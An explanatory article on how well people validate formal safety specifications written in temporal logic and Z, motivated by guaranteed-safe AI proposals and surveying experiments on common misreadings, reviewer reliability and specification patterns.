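# How reliably people can read and approve formal safety specifications

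## What a person is asked to do when approving a formal specification

A formal specification states a system's required behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a machine can check the system against it. Engineers use formal specifications to verify hardware and software designs and to plan robots' movements, and some tools generate a controller directly from the specification. A formal safety specification is meant to prevent harm. It states what a system must never do (two crossing traffic lights must never both be green) or what it must eventually do (a relief valve must open after the pressure rises).

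A person who approves a formal specification judges whether it expresses what its owners intended. Computer scientists call this validation, and only a person can do it, whereas a machine can do verification, which checks a system against the specification. Validation is much less developed than verification. Chechik, Kang and colleagues write in *Specification Engineering*, the report of a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, that researchers understand little about what makes a specification correct or how to confirm that it reflects a user's intent. The participants did not even agree on what counts as a specification. Some meant a document describing a program's expected behaviour, while others would have included nearly any software artefact, even code. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, attributes the difficulty to the lack of an independent check. Programmers can test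 code against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification itself is right, because the intent exists only in the user's head.

### World model, specification, verifier

This judgement now matters a good deal in AI safety. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

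For an AI that controls a pressure vessel, the world model would contain equations for how the pressure builds up and how fast the relief valve can move, along with assumptions about faults. The specification would be a formula about the pressure and the valve. The verifier would search for a proof that, with this controller in charge, no sequence of events possible in the model violates the formula. The search may take a great deal of computation, but checking a finished proof takes little, so the people who rely on the proof need to trust only a small checking program.

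The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has run a programme along these lines since mid-2024. The programme first aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann considers a timely international consensus less likely and focuses on tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, hardware and scientific models. Ammann argues that as proof search scales up, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so these are what people have to understand and audit carefully. If the work succeeds, a small human team would audit the output of a much larger fleet of agents.

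The proof does not catch mistakes that the auditors miss. A certificate establishes that the system satisfies the formula if the world behaves as the model describes, but not that the formula is the right one. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) note in *Little Tricky Logic*, a study of how people understand one widely used specification language, that no safeguard remains if users misunderstand a property they have written, because the tool applies it exactly as written.

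In an example from Lahiri, GPT-4 wrote a specification, in the verification language Dafny, for a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. The first clause said that every element of the result appears in both inputs, and the second said that the result contains no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong". Yet a function that always returns an empty list satisfies both clauses, so a verifier would certify it. Automated testing exposed the gap, and replacing "if" with "if and only if" in the first clause fixed it.

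A specification can be too loose and allow incorrect behaviour, or too strict and forbid behaviour that people need. A rule that a relief valve must stay open at all times would be too strict. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects the incorrect behaviour. For safety, looseness is the more obvious danger, because a system can then be proved to meet its specification and still do harm.

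A correct specification can also stop being correct when the world model changes, because its variables come from that model. Greenman and colleagues give the example of an elevator that must eventually arrive at a floor whenever someone presses the call button there. The formula needs a variable for the call and one for the arrival. Suppose that engineers adopt a new model of the building, with two cars. The old arrival variable no longer exists, so the old formula has no truth value in the new model and the proof that relied on it no longer applies. Someone has to decide whether one car must come or both, and whether a car with jammed doors has "arrived". A less noticeable change can occur when a variable keeps its name but gets a new definition, which changes the formula's meaning without changing its text.

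Ammann treats such revisions as routine, and asks for workflows in which human-AI teams update models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more. When an AI system drafts the new version, it translates the specification from English into logic or from old world-model variables into new ones. A re-approval is a person's decision to accept or reject a new translation of a specification that someone approved earlier.

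### Temporal logic in brief

It is hard to see what an approval demands without reading a few formulas. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs, expresses statements about sequences of states. A state lists the variables that are true at one moment. A trace is one possible history of a system, written as a sequence of states. Greenman and colleagues define traces as infinite, and they write one down by listing a few states and letting the last one repeat.

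A formula is true or false of a whole trace, starting from its first state. The table gives examples of the four temporal operators, using the variables `open` for a valve and `high` for a pressure warning. Empty braces mean that neither variable is true in that state, and the last state of each trace repeats forever.

| Formula | Meaning | Trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `G open` | `open` holds in every state | {open} {open} {} {open} | Violated: the valve is shut in the third state |
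| `F open` | `open` holds in at least one state, now or later | {} {} {open} {} | Satisfied: the third state is enough |
| `X open` | `open` holds in the next state | {open} {} {open} {open} | Violated: only the second state matters, and the valve is shut there |
| `high U open` | `open` holds at some point, and `high` holds in every state before it | {high} {high} {open} {} | Satisfied: `high` lasts until the valve opens |

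F covers the present as well as the future, so `F open` is true if the valve is already open. U requires its second condition to hold eventually, so a trace on which the pressure stays high forever and the valve never opens violates `high U open`.

Operators can nest, and most useful specifications nest them. The running example from here on is a rule for the pressure vessel:

`G(high_pressure → F valve_open)`

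The arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, which is true whenever its left side is false. The formula means that at every moment, if the pressure is high, the valve is open then or later. Suppose the last state of each trace repeats forever. The formula is true on {} {high_pressure} {high_pressure} {valve_open} {}, because the valve is open in the fourth state, after both moments of high pressure. It is false on {high_pressure} {valve_open} {high_pressure} {}, because the valve is not open in the third state or any later one.

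The rule is weaker than it looks. It sets no deadline, so the valve may open a million states after the pressure rises. No finite record of the vessel could prove a violation, because the valve might still open later. The valve may also shut one state after opening, with the pressure still high, as long as it eventually opens again.

Signal temporal logic (STL), which roboticists use a great deal, can express the missing deadline. *RTAMT* (2025), which describes software for monitoring robots and other physical systems, presents STL as LTL with real-time bounds on the temporal operators and with numerical predicates. An STL formula can therefore contain "pressure ≥ 8 bar" where LTL would have a true-or-false variable. `F[a,b]` means "at some time between a and b from now", and `G[a,b]` means "throughout that interval". The formula `G(high_pressure → F[0 s, 5 s] valve_open)` requires that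 whenever pressure is high, the valve is open at some point within the next five seconds.

More precise notations have more conventions for the reader to know. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines STL's until so that the first condition must still hold at the instant the second becomes true. In the LTL of Greenman and colleagues, the first condition has to hold only up to the state before. The last trace in the table therefore satisfies the LTL version, but its counterpart in the paper's STL fails because the pressure is no longer high when the valve opens. The paper also gives the interval of F as a to b, whereas most definitions of STL add the current time to both ends. Someone who took the paper's version literally would conclude that opening the valve once in the first five seconds of operation satisfies the valve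 rule permanently.

A specification also needs a convention for time. *RTAMT* distinguishes discrete time, in which a device samples the signal at a fixed period, from dense time, in which the signal can change at any moment. In discrete time, a pressure spike that starts and ends between two samples does not appear in the trace, so a person who approves the formula is also approving the sampling rate.

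Besides a true-or-false result, STL gives a margin, called robustness, which could help a reviewer see how narrowly a trace passed. For "pressure ≥ 8", the margin is the pressure minus 8. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. However, the margin is measured from the threshold in the formula, so a comfortable margin means little if that threshold is wrong.

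### Four judgements that look alike

"Please review this specification" can be a request for any of four different things.

The reviewer may have to state what the formula means. Greenman and colleagues test this by showing people a formula and asking them to paraphrase it. A correct paraphrase of `not F(not x1)`, for example, is "x1 is always true". This is the kind of reading a colleague does in a code review, and it requires knowledge of the logic but not of the vessel.

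Deciding whether a particular trace satisfies the formula is a separate skill. Greenman and colleagues added such questions after their first round of surveys because a wrong paraphrase can come from confusion about the notation or about what the operators do. A yes-or-no question about one trace isolates confusion about the operators. A computer does this task instantly and without error, and Greenman and colleagues concede that nobody who works with LTL performs it explicitly.

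Approving a formula as safe is much harder, because the reader must judge every behaviour that the formula allows. The reader has to understand the formula, know what can go wrong in the world, and look for bad behaviour that the formula allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave people this task in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asking whether a set of STL constraints would keep an agent out of harm and let it finish its job in a game of capture-the-flag on a grid.

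The valve rule gives an idea of the size of that search. With two variables, `high_pressure` and `valve_open`, each position in a trace has four possible states. Greenman and colleagues use traces of four states followed by a fifth that repeats for ever, which makes 1,024 possible traces. The valve rule allows 683 of them: the 512 in which the valve is open in the repeating state, and 171 of the rest. A reviewer who approves the rule as safe approves all 683, including one in which the pressure is high for four states in a row and the valve opens only in the fifth. Whether that trace is harmless depends on how long a state lasts and how much pressure the vessel can bear, and the formula includes neither. A computer can list the 683 traces, but it cannot mark the dangerous ones unless somebody first defines danger, and that definition would be another specification in need of approval.

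Re-approval also requires the reviewer to compare two statements and judge whether a translation kept the meaning of the original rule. This does not directly test safety, since a faithful translation preserves the faults of a bad rule and an unfaithful one may happen to be safer. The new rule is safe if the old rule was safe, the translation is exact and the new world model introduces no new hazards, but each of those conditions needs its own support. Software can help with the comparison once someone has supplied a dictionary that defines the old variables in terms of the new, because whether two formulas then allow the same traces is a mathematical question. A person still has to judge the dictionary. In the example of the two elevator cars, "arrived" could become "either car has arrived" or "both have", and logic alone cannot determine which is right.

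Doing one of these tasks well is weak evidence that a person can do the next. A person can paraphrase the valve rule perfectly and still approve it for a vessel that bursts within a minute. Someone else may correctly judge every trace a colleague puts forward but never think of the trace that matters.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate, rubber stamp

A reviewer can err by approving a wrong specification or by rejecting a correct one, so measuring reliability requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of wrong specifications that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it combines both kinds of error. If nine in ten specifications are correct, a person who approves every specification is right 90% of the time but has a detection rate of zero.

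For anyone who has to rely on an approval, the useful quantity is a ratio:

P(approve | wrong) / P(approve | correct)

How much an approval lowers the odds that a specification is wrong depends on the chance that the reviewer approves a wrong specification (one minus the detection rate) divided by the chance that the reviewer approves a correct one (one minus the false alarm rate). The closer this ratio is to 0, the more an approval lowers those odds. It is 0 for a reviewer who approves some correct specifications and no wrong ones. It is about 1 for a rubber stamp, a review that approves wrong specifications about as often as correct ones, so that approval carries almost no information.

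An official who signs only one specification in ten, without regard to content, also scores 1 and is a rubber stamp in this sense. The ratio can rise above 1 if wrong specifications look more convincing than correct ones, and an approval then makes it more likely that the specification is wrong. The ratio is undefined for a reviewer who rejects everything, because there are no approvals. It also doesn't count correct specifications that are rejected, so a reviewer who rejects every wrong specification and half of the correct ones still gets a perfect score of 0.

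Measuring either rate requires knowing which specifications are wrong. In an experiment, the researchers settle this beforehand. In ordinary use there is no answer key, for the reason Lahiri gives, so an organisation learns of a missed error only when a test, an accident or a later reader reveals it. What counts as wrong also depends on the task. A specification checked for faithful translation is wrong if it allows different histories from the original, while one checked for safety is wrong if it allows harm. A detection rate measured on either task, or on paraphrasing formulas, cannot be assumed to hold for the others without further evidence.

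## Experiments on how people misread temporal logic

Most of the evidence on how well people read temporal logic comes from a group at Brown University and its collaborators. For *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues surveyed four sets of people between 2020 and 2022. They asked participants to translate formulas into English, write formulas for English sentences, and decide whether a given trace satisfies a given formula.

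### Four rounds of surveys

The first round was meant to find good questions. Because experts tend to forget what beginners find hard, the researchers had 90 students in an applied logic course write questions for one another and answer them. A program called Quizius selected which question to show next, favouring those that produced disagreement while still trying out new ones. The students wrote 177 questions and gave almost 1,800 answers. The researchers identified 15 suspected misconceptions from the wrong answers and built a survey from the most revealing questions.

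In 2021 they gave that survey to the 57 students in the next class, after four lectures on LTL, a lab session and two assignments. It had 19 questions about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. That summer, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL each answered nine questions drawn at random from almost the same pool. Twenty-two of them worked at least partly in formal methods, the field that uses such logics to verify systems. In 2022, 11 students from a third class answered similar questions about a toy locomotive and explained their reasoning aloud over a video call.

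| Wrong answers | Formula to English | English to formula | Trace satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 class (57) | 23% | 47% | 12% |
| Researchers (29) | 15% | 28% | 3% |
| Students thinking aloud (11) | 24% | 47% | 14% |

For the trace questions, Greenman and colleagues give counts of misconceptions but no overall error rate. The last column divides those counts by the number of answers (64 of 513, 4 of 116 and 14 of 99), so it leaves out wrong answers that didn't fit a misconception. It also makes people look slightly better than the other columns do, because someone who guesses at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

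In all three groups, people made about half as many errors when reading as when writing. This is good news for human review, because in the proposals for AI with proven guarantees, a machine writes the formula and a person reads it. Greenman and colleagues conclude that people generally did well at reading, and their research group later gave this as one reason for leaving reading questions out of its teaching software.

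However, the formulas were very short. The reading questions included these four:

- `red → X(X(X red))`
- `X(X(F(X red)))`
- `(red U blue) and G red`
- `G(red → (X(not red) and X(X red)))`

The longest of these formulas has seven operators and one variable. People saw one formula at a time and knew that the system consisted of only three lights. Greenman and colleagues suspect that many other problems arise with more complicated formulas.

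The reading scores may also overstate how well people understand the formulas. A person can turn `red U green` into "red is on until green is on" by replacing the symbols with words, which doesn't show what they think "until" means. The researchers added the trace questions partly for this reason. But the survey gave people neither a realistic system to think about nor a tool for testing formulas, either of which might have helped them. The counts are also small, since the researchers' 15% is about 13 wrong answers out of 87.

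These percentages don't measure how often people catch wrong formulas. Someone who misreads a wrong formula will still reject it unless the misreading matches what the formula's owner intended. Whether human review works therefore depends on which misreadings people make as well as how many.

### The code book

To classify the errors, two researchers developed a code book that listed error types and rules for applying them. In each of eight rounds, they labelled formulas separately and then compared results. On a final test of 28 formulas, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

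In six of the error types, people misunderstand when a condition applies. The examples here use the valve variable `open` and the pressure warning `high` instead of lights. The last state of each trace again repeats forever.

**Implicit G.** The reader supplies an "always" that is not in the formula. Without its G, the valve rule becomes `high → F open`, which applies only to the first state. The trace {} {high} {high} {high} satisfies this formula even though the valve never opens, because the pressure is normal at the start. A reader who takes the formula to mean "whenever the pressure is high, the valve eventually opens" would approve a rule that requires nothing of a vessel that starts at normal pressure. Implicit G was the researchers' most common reading error, with five answers. Four of those were about `red → X(X(X red))`, which they took as a rule for every moment when the red light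 is on.

When writing formulas, people make the corresponding error of leaving out a G that they need. This was the most common writing error in all three groups, and it appeared in at least one answer to every writing question. A writer who omits the G and a reader who assumes it is there can therefore agree on the same wrong reading of the formula.

In the **implicit F** error, the reader assumes an "eventually" that isn't in the formula. The bare formula `open` requires the valve to be open in the first state, but some people accept any trace in which it opens at some point. For example, they would accept {} {open} {open} {open}, although the formula is false there because the valve starts shut. Twelve trace answers from the 2021 class and two from the students thinking aloud showed this error. Greenman and colleagues considered whether people had misunderstood where a trace begins, but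 found no sign of that in what the students said aloud.

**Weak U.** The reader forgets that "until" requires its second condition to come true, and so accepts {high} {high} {high} {high} as satisfying `high U open`. Half of the 2021 class and nine of the eleven students thinking aloud showed this misconception, as did two researchers. It also affects answers to the reading question `(red U blue) and G red`. The correct answer is that red is always on and blue comes on at some point, but a reader with this misconception leaves out the requirement that blue comes on.

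**Exclusive U** is the mistaken belief that the first condition must stop when the second begins. The formula `high U open` is true on the trace {high} {high, open} {high, open}, where the pressure stays high after the valve opens. A reader with this misconception would reject that trace, believing the formula guarantees that the pressure will drop.

Ordinary English encourages people to read "until" as meaning that the first condition ends once the second is met. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a talk about the group's work, compares two sentences about a robot. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops, but "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" does not suggest that the robot leaves at that instant. A formula that requires the motor to stop has to include that condition,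 as in `motor U (not motor and arrived)`.

In a **bad state index** error, the reader applies the right condition at the wrong time. `G(high → open)` requires the valve to be open at the same moment the pressure is high. Some people took the right-hand side of an "if … then" to refer to the next state. They would accept {high} {open} {}, although the formula is false there because the valve is shut in the first state. Writers made the matching error when they wrote "x and y" but meant "x and then y". The researchers found this kind of error in three answers to their reading questions and three answers to their writing questions.

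**Bad state quantification** is a wrong or unnecessary F, G or U. Typically, the writer puts an extra G inside an until. For example, someone who means that the pressure warning stays on until the valve opens might write `(G high) U open`. The trace {high} {high} {open} {} fits that intention but violates the formula, because `G high` requires the warning to stay on forever. Only people writing formulas made this error. Greenman and colleagues attribute its absence from the reading answers to their choice of questions.

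The remaining labels cover simpler problems, such as missing parentheses or a wrong "and", and answers too confused to classify. Another label covers English sentences with two reasonable meanings. For example, "Blue will turn on" was supposed to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some students wrote a formula for a change from off to on, so their answers don't show that they misunderstood the logic.

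Not all of these errors are equally bad for safety. Implicit G and exclusive U make a formula look stricter than it is, so the reader may approve a specification that allows harm. Weak U and implicit F make a formula look looser than it is, so the reader is more likely to raise a false alarm or to miss that the rule is too strict. (The directions reverse when the misread part stands under a "not" or to the left of an arrow.)

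The catch-all label "other implicit" covers further cases where people saw a restriction that is not there. For example, several people read `G(red → (X(not red) and X(X red)))` as "red blinks forever", but the formula is also true if the red light never comes on. Greenman and colleagues see a kind of confirmation bias in these answers, and think people might have avoided the error if the question had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that does not.

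Replacing symbols with English words can also cause errors. The 2021 class used Electrum, a language that writes X as `after`. Several students used the word to join two events, as in English, and wrote "red after (not red)". Electrum silently inserted an "and" at the space and accepted the formula. As a result, one student's answer required the light to be on and off at once, which no trace can satisfy. The course replaced `after` with `next_state` the following year, apparently with some success, and the maintainers of the related language Alloy agreed to stop inserting "and" at spaces within a line.

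### Traces that end

LTL describes infinite traces, but test runs and log files end. Many tools therefore use LTLf, a variant that applies the same symbols to finite traces, where the same formula can have a different meaning. On a finite trace, the valve rule `G(high_pressure → F valve_open)` requires the valve to open by the end of the trace, so a finished log can show a violation. Similarly, `X open` is always false in the last state because there is no next state.

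For *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) collected more than 3,000 answers from five surveys. Three compared LTLf with ordinary LTL. Two of these went to students on a UK university course on self-programming agents, and the third went to attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace logics and to their colleagues. The other two surveys covered only ordinary LTL and went to students on a US course in embedded systems.

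| Wrong answers | Formula to English | English to formula | Trace satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 (22) | 16% | 21% | 2% |
| UK students, 2024 (18) | 16% | 25% | 3% |
| Symposium (24) | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| US students, before a lecture on LTL (31) | 48% | 66% | 27% |
| US students, after it (24) | 39% | 63% | 20% |

The surveys had different numbers of each kind of question, so the rows are not strictly comparable. In particular, the symposium's rates do not prove that the experts knew less than the UK students, because the experts had 15 minutes at a conference and only 11 of them claimed to know LTLf specifically. Within each row, though, participants again did better at reading than at writing. This was true of all eight groups across the two studies, although the difference was small for the UK students.

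How well people read temporal logic depends a great deal on who they are. The 2023 UK students took the earlier study's LTL survey before turning to LTLf and got 92% right. The US students took nearly the same survey after their lecture and got 64% right. The UK students were in the last year of a degree or on a master's course and had chosen a subject built around temporal logic, while the US course spent little time on it and awarded marks for participation. The gap therefore cannot be attributed to teaching alone, but it suggests that an organisation should test its own reviewers before relying on a published average.

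Participants made new errors with finite traces, mostly about trace length. For example, some read `red and not X(blue)` as "the first state must be red and the second state must not be blue". But a trace consisting of a single red state also satisfies the formula, because `X(blue)` is false when there is no second state.

The blinking formula causes more serious confusion. In ordinary LTL, `G(red → (X(not red) and X(X red)))` allows a light that blinks forever. On a finite trace, each red state still requires another one two states later, but the trace ends before the last requirement can be met. The formula therefore forbids the red light from ever coming on. Seven answers missed this, including one from the symposium. One student correctly described the blinking and added that the trace must have at least three states. A person who approves a formula needs to know whether the verifier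 will use ordinary LTL or the finite-trace version, because the formula does not show which.

The 2024 study also found new errors in ordinary LTL. Some beginners thought `X(X(X red))` means that red stays on for three states, when it only requires red to be on in the state three steps ahead. A few people expected a condition inside G to apply once, skip some states and then apply again.

In the most widespread of the new errors, fourteen people translated "red is on exactly once" as `F(red and X(G(not red)))`, which means that at some moment red is on and afterwards stays off. The trace {red} {} {red} {} satisfies that formula, even though red is on twice. A correct version is `(not red) U (red and X(G(not red)))`, which also requires red to be off beforehand. In their symposium slides for *Little Tricky Logics*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues wonder whether people who make this mistake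 are assuming "implicit good behavior", in this case that red was not on earlier.

### Slips and misconceptions

A wrong answer can come from a slip, caused by tiredness, a misread question or a stray click, or from a misconception about what the logic means. Greenman and colleagues ran the think-aloud round mainly to tell the two apart, since a single wrong answer on paper could come from either. The difference matters because many people can share a misconception and make the same mistake every time, whereas slips vary between people and occasions.

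The "exactly once" error is widely shared. In the earlier study, two formal methods researchers and 15 students made it. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper and have heard it in talks. Their project began at a talk where a roboticist introduced LTL to an audience that knew something about it. He didn't notice an error in his tutorial and, as far as two of the researchers present could tell, neither did anyone else in the audience.

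Even researchers who study these errors make them. *Little Tricky Logic* calls the formula `G(red) U (not red)` unsatisfiable, but any trace that starts with the red light off satisfies it, because under the paper's definition an until is true if its second condition holds in the first state. The code book also gives `F x` as an example of a wrong answer where `(not x) U x` was expected. The two formulas are equivalent, because if x ever holds, there is a first moment at which it does. Neither mistake should affect the students' error rates for writing formulas, since software compared the meaning of their formulas with the correct answers. But four authors and the journal's reviewers missed both mistakes, and the second reappears in a 2025 paper by the same group.

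Shared misconceptions weaken the usual remedy for human error, which is to add a second reviewer. If one reviewer misses an eighth of errors, it is tempting to conclude that two reviewers miss an eighth of an eighth. That is correct only if every error is equally hard to see. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular error, and suppose that over all the errors p has mean μ and variance σ². For two reviewers who work separately,

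P(both miss) = μ² + σ²

The more the errors differ in difficulty, the larger σ² becomes and the less the second reviewer adds.

Suppose that a reviewer misses 5% of most errors, through inattention alone, but that one error in ten rests on a misconception that 80% of reviewers share and that makes them miss it. That is about the proportion of students thinking aloud who showed the weak U misconception. One reviewer then misses 12.5% of errors on average. If reviewers' misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss 1.6% of errors and three would all miss 0.2%. Under these assumptions, the figures are instead 6.6% and 5.1%. The second reviewer catches most of the errors the first missed through inattention, but the third adds little because most of the remaining errors rest on the shared misconception. The proportions are illustrative, and the real size of the effect is unknown because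 nobody in these studies reviewed specifications in pairs.

The example also assumes that errors occur independently of what reviewers believe. In practice, the writer may share the reviewers' misconception, and then the specification is most likely to be wrong where the reviewers cannot see it. Verification may not catch the error either. Greenman and colleagues point out that a system and its formula can be wrong in the same way, in which case the tool finds no counterexample. An engineer who believes that "until" switches the motor off might build a controller that leaves it running and write a formula that permits this, and the proof would still succeed.

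A second reviewer should add more if their training differs from the first reviewer's, and a second check should add more if it is of a different kind. A well-chosen trace can expose each of the six misconceptions described above, and someone who misreads a formula may still recognise a bad trace. Prasad and colleagues have since reused the survey answers to test review by example, and other work has searched the same data for affirmation bias, the tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is.

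### Can people unlearn a misconception?

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the LTL Tutor, a free online program that treats slips and misconceptions differently. A slip needs only a correction, but a person with a misconception will make the same error on the next formula. People using the program choose the formula that matches an English sentence, or judge traces.

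The wrong options come from the code book. The program takes a correct formula and rewrites it as someone with a given misconception might. From `G(engine → F headlight)`, "whenever the engine is on, the headlight is on then or later", it produces three decoys:

- `engine → F headlight` (implicit G)
- `G(engine → headlight)` (implicit F)
- `F(engine → headlight)` (bad state quantification)

After a wrong choice, the tutor shows a trace on which the chosen formula and the correct one differ. It also keeps a running estimate of which misconceptions the user has, giving more weight to recent errors, and asks more questions about the most likely ones. Once a user has made five errors, it explains the most likely misconception in general terms.

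By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. Of the wrong answers, 29% matched the "implicit G" error and 24% matched "other implicit". In both, people usually think a formula requires more than it does, which is dangerous when approving a safety rule because the rule is weaker than the reviewer thinks. Choosing a formula from a list is also closer to reviewing than writing one is. However, the 23% includes the trace questions, and the users were whoever came to the site, many of them through courses.

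There is little evidence so far that the tutor corrects people's misreadings. The 2025 paper describes the program and its use but does not test whether people learn from it. Prasad and colleagues address this in their 2026 talk with a statistical model that relates a person's chance of answering correctly to the number of questions already answered, allowing for differences between students and between formulas. The model has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the tutor's effect from that of the logic course many users were taking at the same time. It also measures success on the tutor's own questions, which are as short as those in the surveys, and not on specifications that someone has to approve.

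## Experiments comparing formal notations

People may misread temporal logic because they reason badly about time, or because they reason badly about any formal notation. The oldest experiments on reading formal specifications help separate these explanations because they used Z, a language based on set theory and ordinary logic that has no temporal operators. A Z specification describes a system's state and the operations that change it. Each operation is a list of conditions on the variables before and after it, with a prime marking the later value. For example, `valve′ = open` means that the valve is open when the operation has finished.

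### Everyday reasoning in Z

*Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1998) describes four experiments with a total of 120 people who knew Z. Most were university staff, and the rest were students and software professionals. The participants had used Z for an average of 4.6 years, and 110 of them had studied formal logic. Each question showed a short piece of Z and four possible conclusions, one of which was that nothing followed. Participants worked unsupervised and without time pressure.

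In the experiment on "if … then", which the paper describes in the most detail, twenty people saw rules about coloured shapes and another twenty saw rules about realistic systems. One realistic rule was that if a reactor's cooler is above its maximum temperature, the reported status is not OK. A reader can reason from such a rule in four ways, two of which are mistaken.

| Form of reasoning | The reader learns that | What follows | Correct answers |
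|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | the cooler is too hot | the status is not OK | 98% |
| Modus tollens | the status is OK | the cooler is not too hot | 83% |
| Denying the antecedent | the cooler is not too hot | nothing | 85% |
| Affirming the consequent | the status is not OK | nothing | 73% |

The percentages cover all the questions of each form. The paper's list gives the last two figures in reverse, but affirming the consequent is the hardest form in both the paper's discussion and its statistical model, so the labels in the list are probably swapped.

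Someone who commits either fallacy reads "if" as "if and only if", which makes the rule look stricter than it is, as with implicit G. Such a reader would see nothing wrong with the specification in Lahiri's two-array example, where the specification needed "if and only if".

Psychologists had already found such errors in people reasoning in ordinary language. One cause is matching bias, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it mentions the same things as the rule, even if the rule doesn't apply. In one of the Z questions, the rule was that if the shape is a circle, the colour afterwards is not blue. Participants learned that the colour afterwards was not blue and had to say what this revealed about the shape. It reveals nothing, because the rule doesn't restrict the colour of other shapes, but the rule mentions "circle", which was one of the options. On the worst question of this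 form, 45% of one group affirmed the consequent. Vinter and colleagues found signs of matching bias in both fallacies among people who saw coloured shapes.

In this experiment, realistic names raised accuracy from 79% to 90%, but they also brought signs of belief bias, in which people accept a conclusion because it sounds plausible. In the other experiments, the group with abstract names did better on many tasks. A reviewer who reads a meaningful name such as `valve_open` knows what the formula is about, but may rely on what they know about valves instead of working out what the formula requires.

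Siu and colleagues reviewed the Z studies before running their own experiment. They write that years of experience predicted accuracy best, while short courses helped people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly. The 1998 paper supports part of this. Accuracy correlated with years of Z experience (0.41) and slightly more strongly with people's own ratings of their expertise (0.45). In the statistical model, novices had about a sixth of the experts' odds of answering correctly, but people who called themselves proficient did as well as the experts. For questions this short, getting past the beginner stage seems to have mattered more than becoming an expert.

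The model also predicts that the phrasing of a rule affects how often readers draw the right conclusion from it. In one missile specification, a rule states that if the missile's position differs from the target's, the report is a miss. Given a report of a hit, the reader has to conclude that the positions are the same. This takes modus tollens, and the model gives a novice a 79% chance of getting it right. If the rule is rewritten in the logically equivalent form that a hit implies equal positions, the reader needs only modus ponens, and the novice's predicted chance rises to 97%.

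These predictions are less reliable than they seem because Vinter and colleagues fitted the model to the same answers it describes. The model classifies 88% of those answers correctly, but about 85% of them were right, so always predicting a right answer would be nearly as accurate.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Sixteen years later, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They tested 25 students with about two months' training in Z from an optional course. For each of 14 multiple-choice questions, the students read a small specification and some input data, then chose the possible results. They correctly answered 89% of the questions about mathematical symbols, 79% of those about implications ("if … then") and 63% of those about incomplete operations. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer inferred that people widely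 understand implications, and that the earlier findings "do not necessarily hold".

The figures themselves differ little. The students correctly answered 83% of questions with a single implication, about the same as the average across the earlier experiment on "if … then". Their score fell to 66% when one implication contained another, but Vinter and colleagues had not yet tested nested rules.

Siu and colleagues object that everyone in the 2014 study was taking a course on formal methods, and that the best score was only for recognising symbols. The first objection is fair, but the second understates what the students did, because they had to work out what a specification did to particular data. For anyone interested in approval, a more serious limitation is that the paper gives no detection rate. In a second questionnaire, the students had to decide whether a specification matched an English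 description, but Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer report which styles they preferred and how long they took, not how often they judged correctly.

The score of 63% is the most worrying for safety. A Z operation can change any variable in its state unless a condition fixes that variable's new value. Suppose an operation called SoundAlarm has the single condition `alarm′ = on`. A programmer would expect the relief valve to stay as it was, because a program variable keeps its value until an instruction changes it. In Z, the valve could open or close unless the specification also includes `valve′ = valve`. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer suspect that their students were reading the specifications as programs. They advise writers to make each operation cover every situation in which someone might use it.

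This error closely resembles the most common misreading of LTL. The student who assumes that the valve doesn't change and the student who supplies a missing "always" both read in a restriction that the specification doesn't contain. Temporal operators cause additional errors, such as reading U as weak, but removing them would not have helped either student. Neither group of researchers tested the same people on both notations, so how much harder LTL is than Z remains unknown.

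### Specification patterns

One remedy is to stop showing people formulas. In the late 1990s, Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published a collection of property specification patterns, which are templates for common engineering requirements. A person picks a pattern and fills in the names of events or states, and a tool inserts them into a fixed LTL formula.

| Pattern | LTL formula |
|---|---|
| `high_pressure` leads to `valve_open` | `G(high_pressure → F valve_open)` |
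| `self_test` precedes `heater_on` | `(not heater_on) W self_test` |

The first row is the valve rule, an instance of the "response" pattern. The second is a "precedence" pattern, which keeps the heater off until a self-test has happened. W, or "weak until", works like U, except that the second condition need never come true if the first holds forever. A vessel that nobody ever tests or heats therefore obeys the second rule.

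With U in place of W, the formula would also require a self-test to happen at some point. This is an easy mistake to make. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) gives `(not activity_2) U activity_1` as a correct formula for the rule that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened. If neither activity ever happens, the rule is satisfied but the formula is false. People who use the pattern avoid this error because the template already contains the right operator.

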